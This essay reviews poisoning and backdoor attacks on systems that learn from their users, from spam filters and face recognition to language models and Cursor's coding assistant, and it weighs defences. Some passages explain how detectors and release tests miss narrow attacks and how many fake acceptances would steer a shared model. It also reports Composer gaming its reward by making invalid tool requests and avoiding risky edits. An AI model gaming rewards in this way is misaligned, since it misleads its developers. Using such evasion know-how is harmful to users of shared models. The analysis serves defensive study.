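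A made-up example with two weights shows why a developer would want both purification and recovery. Suppose that moving the weights by $d_1$ and $d_2$ raises the loss on clean data by $\frac{1}{2}(10d_1^2+0.1d_2^2)$ and the loss on triggered data by $\frac{1}{2}(d_1^2+4d_2^2)$. Purification moves both weights by 1. This raises the triggered loss by 2.5, which weakens the backdoor, but it also raises the clean loss by about 5. Returning only the first weight to its old value leaves the clean loss 0.05 above where it started and the triggered loss 2.0 above. Returning both weights would restore the backdoor, so the recovery has to be selective.

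Such a repair depends on the trigger and the clean skills using different weights, or the same weights to different degrees. Lin, Ye and colleagues tested their repair against their own version of CBACL, with a 5% poisoning rate in each infected task. CBACL uses anchor features to help a backdoor survive ordinary later training, but it is not designed to resist purification.

Two existing attacks suggest how an informed attacker might respond. The latent task backdoor puts the trigger in the neurons that matter most for a clean task, which a recovery stage would need to restore. P-Trojan uses a trigger that clean training reinforces, so any recovery that uses clean data could bring the backdoor back. Until someone tests the method against attacks like these, its success is evidence about only one kind of backdoor.

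### Checking a language model after each update

A language-model service can check the model itself after each update. In one proposed detector, the operator keeps a set of harmful texts secret from attackers and measures the model's perplexity on it before and after the update. If perplexity drops sharply, the update has made harmful answers more likely, and the operator can discard it.

The detector is well suited to catching attacks in which the user supplies the openings of compliant answers, because these attacks weakened refusals in almost every category of harm. Such a broad change should lower perplexity across the private set, regardless of which requests the operator included.

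The same kind of detector missed every successful attack on Qwen3-8B by P-TAP, which poisons a model over a conversation. The detector can succeed in one case and fail in the other because P-TAP's updates are narrow. Feng and colleagues found that they hardly affect the model's answers to other harmful requests. If the private set holds 100 texts and an update lowers the log-perplexity of one related text by 0.5, the average over the set falls by only 0.005, which ordinary updates could easily hide.

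Most of the gain from P-TAP's updates also came through the model's earlier replies. Testing the updated weights on separate texts leaves out those replies, so even a larger private set would miss this part of the attack. The detector failed even though P-TAP was not designed to evade it.

### Screening what users type

Filtering incoming messages worked much better in Feng and colleagues' tests, flagging all 100 attack conversations before the final request. Unlike with a fixed model, the operator does not have to block a flagged message. The service can answer it as usual and leave it out of the update, or return the adapter to its starting state. After a false alarm, the model adapts slightly less, but the user still gets an answer.

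The filter got its perfect score against an attacker who wrote the messages in advance and didn't try to hide their subject. Evading the filter may weaken the attack, though. Updates helped P-TAP only when the messages were both harmful and on the topic of the final request, which also makes them easy to flag. The two multi-turn jailbreaks that avoid explicitly harmful content until the end gained almost nothing from the updates. An attacker could still look for messages that seem harmless to the filter but move the weights in the harmful direction, as PACOL does with images, and the filter should be tested against this.

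Screening for harmful content cannot catch damage from harmless text, such as the ordinary instruction-following prompts that weakened refusals in Khattar and colleagues' experiments. Testing the updated model might reveal the change if the operator measures refusals directly rather than relying on perplexity alone.

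## Which deployed systems learn from their users, and what do the attacks imply for them?

Spam filters learned from their users long before chatbots did, and people have attacked them for about as long. In 2008, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues tested attacks on SpamBayes, an open-source filter with more than 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation runs one filter for all its staff and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly, on everybody's mail. They also assumed that the attacker can only send email and that the organisation correctly labels the attacker's messages as spam.

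In the simplest attack, each message contains a whole English dictionary. Once the filter trains on these messages, it treats ordinary words as signs of spam and blocks legitimate mail. With 101 attack messages in a training set of 10,000 (about 1%), the filter made so many mistakes that most users would have gained nothing from keeping it on.

A made-up example shows why so few messages are enough. SpamBayes scores a word by dividing the share of spam messages that contain it by the sum of that share and the share of legitimate messages that contain it. Suppose the training set has 5,000 messages of each kind, and a word appears in 20 legitimate messages and one spam message. Ignoring a small correction for rare words, its score is 0.05, close to the legitimate end of the scale. After 101 dictionary messages are added as spam, the word appears in 102 of 5,101 spam messages and scores 0.83.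 The score rises this much because the added messages, though only about 1% of the training set, outnumber the messages that contain any one uncommon word.

The dictionary messages are easy to notice because they are so long. When they made up 2% of the messages, they contained six to seven times as many words as all the other mail together. A second, less conspicuous attack targets a single email, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The attacker sends spam containing words that the bid is likely to contain. In a test with only 20 target emails, an attacker who guessed 30% of a target's words and added 300 such messages to an inbox of 5,000 changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets.

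Nelson and colleagues also tested a defence that measures how each message affects the filter before adding it to the training data. It caught every dictionary message without rejecting any ordinary spam, but it could not detect the messages aimed at a single email, because their effect appears only when that email arrives. The perplexity check on language models failed against P-TAP for a similar reason.

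These experiments used an archive of old email, but spammers have also attacked a live system, Gmail. Bursztein (2018), in *Attacks against machine learning*, reports that they tried to shift the boundary of Gmail's filter by marking large amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein does not state whether any of them changed what the filter let through, or how often Google retrained it.

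He recommends that developers limit how many training examples one user or small group can contribute. He also recommends comparing each new classifier with the old one on the same traffic, for instance in a "dark launch", where the new one runs without affecting users. Finally, he advises keeping a fixed, curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new version must classify correctly before release. Gmail also combines several classifiers with a reputation system, so a spammer who skews one classifier still has to get past the others.

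### Face recognition and Tay

Some face-recognition systems keep learning what their owner looks like. A fixed neural network turns each photograph into a list of features, and the device compares these with a stored template, a set of features from earlier photographs. When a new photograph matches well enough, the system may add its features to the template to keep up with beards, glasses and ageing. *Biometric Backdoors* (Lovisotto, Eberz and Martinovic, 2019) describes Apple's Face ID as updating its template after a successful match of good quality, and also after a failed match that the user promptly follows with the correct passcode. Windows Hello, by contrast, required a PIN or password before each update.

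Their attacker has physical access to the sensor and one picture of the owner, but doesn't know the stored template. The attacker presents a series of altered faces, each slightly closer to the attacker's own face but still similar enough to the template for the system to accept it. Eventually the system accepts both the attacker and the owner. Kloft and Laskov's attacker shifts the centre of an anomaly detector in a similar way, but here each step requires a visit to the device. The owner is unlikely to notice, because their own face still works.

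The attack succeeded in over 70% of cases with fewer than ten attempts to add a face when the attacker knew the feature network, and in about 15% when the attacker had to prepare the faces on other networks. Lovisotto and colleagues tested it on research face-recognition networks, so the rates may not carry over to a commercial phone. Their defence looks for successive updates that all move the template in the same direction. It detected over 99% of attacks after two added faces. When it was tuned to miss attacks as often as it flagged legitimate changes, both error rates were 7–14%.

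This attack has the same cause as attacks on test-time adaptation, though it is not strictly one of them because the face network's weights never change. The system treats its own decision to accept a face as evidence that the face belongs to the owner, much as pseudo-labelling treats a prediction as a correct label.

Tay, the best-known case, is also the least clear. Microsoft released this chatbot on Twitter in March 2016 and soon withdrew it, after it began posting racist and sexist messages in response to users. Ingram (2016) reports Microsoft's explanation that some of the bot's responses were inappropriate "as it learns", but MIT Technology Review's *How to Fix Microsoft’s Offensive Chatbot Using Tips from Marvin Minsky* (2016) disputes the word "learning" and describes a system designed to incorporate text from its conversations with users. A bot that stored and reused users' sentences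 would have looked much the same from outside as one that updated its weights. Tay therefore shows that users can corrupt what a system tells other people, but it is poor evidence about weight updates.

### A coding assistant with a new version every few hours

Most language-model companies release new versions only occasionally. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has described two products that learn from users much faster. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes the first, a model that suggests the programmer's next edit, which the programmer can accept by pressing Tab. Cursor turns every acceptance or rejection into a reward and updates the shared model with reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded behaviour more likely. Releasing each version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its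 predecessor, and users accepted its suggestions 28% more often.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar process for Composer, Cursor's model for longer programming tasks. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version. Cursor turns the users' reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests the new version. If the tests show no significant loss of quality, Cursor releases it. A cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live traffic, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

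It is harder to tell how much of Composer's later progress came this way. In May 2026, Cursor released Composer 2.5, which it built from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, the same open checkpoint it had used for Composer 2. Starting again from a fixed checkpoint would discard any malicious changes that had since accumulated in the weights, unless the developer reused the data that caused them.

### Products that keep their weights fixed

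Jain calls Cursor's approach unusual, since most other providers train on fixed datasets or pay people to label data, then release a new model every few months. A year later, in November 2026, an article in the business magazine Inc. Russia still described language models as limited to what they learned in training, with developers filling the gaps through web search, external databases or expensive retraining. The Indian Express' *Why AI systems don’t learn on their own* summarizes a March 2026 paper by Emmanuel Dupoux, Yann LeCun and Jitendra Malik, which argues more broadly that deployed systems stop learning and need teams of engineers to collect new data and retrain them.

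Hospitals have a stronger reason to keep models fixed. In October 2026, Newsbeast's *Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη στα νοσοκομεία* ("Artificial intelligence in hospitals") quoted Farhad Abtahi of the Karolinska Institute in Sweden as saying that most AI medical devices are "locked" after approval. Any improvement requires retraining and validation, even though new scanners and different patients can make the old version less accurate. Abtahi and his colleagues developed a framework called AEGIS for deciding when to release an updated model. It can approve the update, approve it conditionally, refer it for clinical review or reject it. A separate alarm can signal trouble in the version already in use. Patients' scans can still affect a later version, but people have a chance to check that version before it is released.

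Factories are a middle case. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) announced a continual-learning feature from MVTec, an industrial vision software maker, for adapting models to changing production environments. The operator of such a tool decides when to retrain, so the model does not change with every image. *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing* (Feuerriegel, 2026) used five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. Models had to learn each new configuration without forgetting older ones still in production. Continual learning methods cut cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives, which included ordinary fine-tuning and a separate model for each configuration.

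A factory's data come mostly from its own machines, so strangers cannot poison them through a public service. An attacker would need access to the production line, the sensors or a supplier's data. But Feuerriegel's reason for using continual learning is that manufacturers often cannot keep all their historical sensor data, and this lack of old data is what lets damage to an old task go unnoticed in the attack by Han and colleagues. A manufacturer could remove much of the attacker's advantage by keeping a small test set for every configuration. With 200 labelled examples for each of 25 configurations, this would take only 5,000 examples.

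### What could a malicious user teach a shared coding model?

Cursor's simplified reward for Tab makes it possible to estimate how much influence a user's feedback could have. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If $p$ is the probability that a user accepts a suggestion, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

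so the model learns to show suggestions that users accept more than 25% of the time. Now suppose that attackers make a share $v$ of the requests in one coding situation and always accept a particular bad suggestion. The model will learn to show it if

$$(1-v)\,p + v > 0.25$$

If honest users accept the suggestion 10% of the time, the attackers need just over a sixth of the requests. Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day in 2025, so changing its behaviour everywhere would take about 80 million extra requests a day. But in a rare situation that honest users meet 1,000 times a day, such as code that uses an obscure library, just over 200 extra requests a day would be enough. The same number of rejections would hide a suggestion that honest users accept 30% of the time. As with SpamBayes, the attackers' share of the relevant examples matters more than their share of the whole stream.

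The calculation leaves out several obstacles. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated, and a neural network doesn't learn each situation separately, so feedback from similar code would dilute the attackers' influence. Reinforcement learning of this kind also rewards only suggestions the model already makes. An attacker could try to prompt an unusual suggestion with text in their own code and then accept it, but the model might learn to make that suggestion only when the text is present.

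Jackson and colleagues point out that the feedback is noisy and that Composer needs large batches to improve, so one account's behaviour should have little effect on the model. Their post describes tests before each release but no limit on how much feedback a user or group can contribute. Such a limit was Bursztein's first precaution for spam filters. Cursor may have one without publishing it.

The post also describes two cases in which shared updates went wrong without an attacker. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a command that the software could not run. The model learned to make invalid requests on tasks it was likely to fail, because it was then not penalised for failing. In the second case, part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of attempting risky edits.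 The engineers saw the edit rate falling in their monitoring and changed the reward. An attacker who found a flaw like this could supply many examples of the behaviour it rewards, and each response would look like normal use.

### Models with several speeds of learning

Some research designs build updating into the model itself. Titans, which Google researchers published in December 2024, pairs a large frozen model with a small memory module. According to Transformer, the module changes its own weights when the model reads something surprising. In November 2025, Google introduced Nested Learning, a framework that treats a network as a set of learning problems, each with its own update rate. According to an IBM article, fast parts handle the immediate context, slower ones store more stable patterns, and the deep layers stay mostly fixed.

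Google's prototype, Hope, predicted text better than a standard transformer and scored higher on common-sense reasoning tests. It also did well at finding a particular fact in a long text. Gabe Goodhart, an AI architect at IBM, told the company's publication that these results do not solve the problem of forgetting. He said that users trust current models partly because their weights are fixed, and that a model that behaves differently for each user raises questions about security and consistency.

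The security of such a design depends on whether the operator resets the fast weights after each conversation or shares one memory across all users. Updating on surprise also gives an attacker some control over how much the model learns, because it is easy to write text that a model predicts badly. Feng and colleagues attacked a service whose update rule favors similar inputs.

### Have the forecasts come true?

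In mid-2025, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the lack of continual learning a major bottleneck for AI that would not disappear within the next few years. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, later agreed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was more optimistic, saying in August 2025 that the company had some evidence that the problem was "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that someone would solve continual learning "in a satisfying way" during 2026. The researcher Nathan Lambert, quoted in Transformer, thought that scaling up existing systems would produce much the same abilities without a separate solution.

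By late November 2026, research had made progress on parts of the problem. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) reports an experiment by Jiajun Fan, Ge Liu and colleagues in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of its own weights. Its best edit raised its accuracy on 490 mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session started from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate. Three smaller versions either made no edit or damaged themselves. The researchers asked that a person approve every model produced this way.

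Another method, Synapse from the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses one language model to write training material about new events for another. On questions about fictional events set between 2030 and 2035, it raised Llama 3.1's accuracy to 73.7%, compared with 63.3% for one of the best alternative methods. Models updated with Synapse sometimes reproduced exact figures less well, and an ordinary database search was better for those questions. According to Inc. Russia, the researchers had not yet tested Synapse on learning continuously from real news.

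These results do not show a model that learns from months of work as a person does, the ability at issue in the debate. Douglas's forecast still had a few weeks left, but "satisfying" is vague enough that people could disagree about the outcome. Amodei gave an opinion about difficulty, without a date, so events up to November 2026 can neither confirm nor refute it. Cursor's rapid releases might count as continual learning in a loose sense, but they improve one shared model from pooled feedback and do not let the assistant learn a particular programmer's habits.

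### Who can be harmed, and for how long?

The table shows what the experiments imply for each scope of update. It lists shared batch statistics and shared weights separately because their effects last for very different lengths of time.

| Scope of the update | Who can be harmed | How long the harm lasts | Most relevant experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One request | Mainly people outside the service, if the user acts on a dangerous answer; also the user, if the model trains on a document that someone else planted | One answer | Antonelli and colleagues: supplied openings raised average ASR@10 from 4% to 93–95%; nobody tested planted documents |
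| One session | The same people, over the rest of a conversation | Until the conversation ends | Feng and colleagues: updates added 22 points to average ASR@10 |
| One user | The account's owner, if another person can get inputs into the account | Until the owner enrols again or the operator resets the adapter | Lovisotto and colleagues: over 70% success with a known network, about 15% with an unknown one |
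| Everyone in one batch | People whose inputs share the attacker's batch | One batch | Wu and colleagues: with 5% of the batch, 93–99.5% success on ImageNet-C and 23–26% on CIFAR-10-C |
| Everyone, through shared weights | All later users | Until a reset, a rollback or enough benign training; some backdoors survive clean training | Su and colleagues: with 10% of the stream, Tent's error rose from 20.7% to 39.2%; Nelson and colleagues: 1% of the mail made a shared filter useless; Cui and colleagues: a trigger still worked after two rounds of clean training |

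There is little evidence about attacks on the kind of service that Cursor describes. The image experiments test shared weights without human feedback, and the spam experiments use a much simpler model. Khattar and colleagues' test of shared updates in language models is closer, but about 38% of their training pool was malicious. None of these studies used pooled acceptances and rejections from ordinary customers. The one-user row relies on face templates rather than a personal adapter for a language model, so it is a better guide to who is exposed than to how often an attack would work.

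### The case against shared live updates, and the case for managing them

When a service updates shared weights during use, any customer could influence the answers every other customer receives. An attacker may also need much less influence than the size of the service suggests, as the calculation for rare coding situations shows. If the service updates every few hours, a bad version can reach many users before anyone examines it closely.

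The strongest reply is that operators can choose a narrower scope, such as a separate adapter for each user, so that an ordinary user's malicious feedback affects only that user. But each adapter then has less data to learn from. A programmer who accepts 50 suggestions a day provides little evidence about which suggestions are good, and Composer's engineers needed large batches even with feedback from all their users. Separate models are also harder to test, which is part of Goodhart's concern about consistency. An operator can run a long set of tests on one shared model, but probably not on a million adapters after every session.

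Jackson and colleagues are exploring an intermediate option, in which Composer adapts to a particular organisation or type of work. This would protect other organisations from a malicious employee, but that employee would supply a larger share of their own organisation's data than of a pool of all users' data. In a company with 50 programmers who use the tool equally, one account would supply 2% of the feedback. That is twice the share that made SpamBayes useless, although a coding model is unlikely to be as fragile as a filter that scores single words.

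Slower updates help only if the operator uses the time to screen the data, for example by finding groups of accounts that behave alike and removing their feedback before it affects the weights. SpamBayes could wait a week between training runs and still learn the dictionary messages, since nobody removed them from the training set. Delay also has a drawback for Cursor, whose method works best when the feedback comes from the version being trained. With a new version every five hours, a week's delay would mean training on feedback from a version about 34 releases old. Cursor could instead release less often, but its model would improve more slowly.

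Testing before release works well against broad damage, such as a dictionary attack or a large fall in accuracy, but poorly against narrow damage, because the test set must contain the targeted email or the backdoor's trigger to reveal the attack. If the operator compares each version only with the previous one and tolerates a loss of 0.5 points, an attacker could lower the score by 10 points in 20 releases, or a little over four days at Cursor's pace. A fixed test set with a fixed minimum score, as Bursztein recommends, would stop this.

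An operator can roll back a poisoned update once it is discovered. This is simple when the bad version is a few hours old. But at one release every five hours, a poisoned version could have about 144 descendants after a month, and returning to the last safe version would also remove a month of useful learning. An operator who had kept the training data could replay it without the attacker's examples, but that takes more computing and requires storing customers' interactions for longer, which privacy rules may not allow.

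How much of this effort is worthwhile depends on how much the updates help. Composer's updates reportedly improved quality by about 2–3%, while users accepted the new Tab model's suggestions 28% more often. In the Bosch study, continual learning reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% relative to the alternatives. A hospital might reasonably refuse even large gains until it has checked each version, whereas a programmer can usually reject a bad code suggestion in a moment. A chat assistant can get part of the benefit without changing its weights, by searching the web or consulting stored notes, so the case for giving it shared live updates is weaker than for a suggestion tool that learns from hundreds of millions of small decisions a day.
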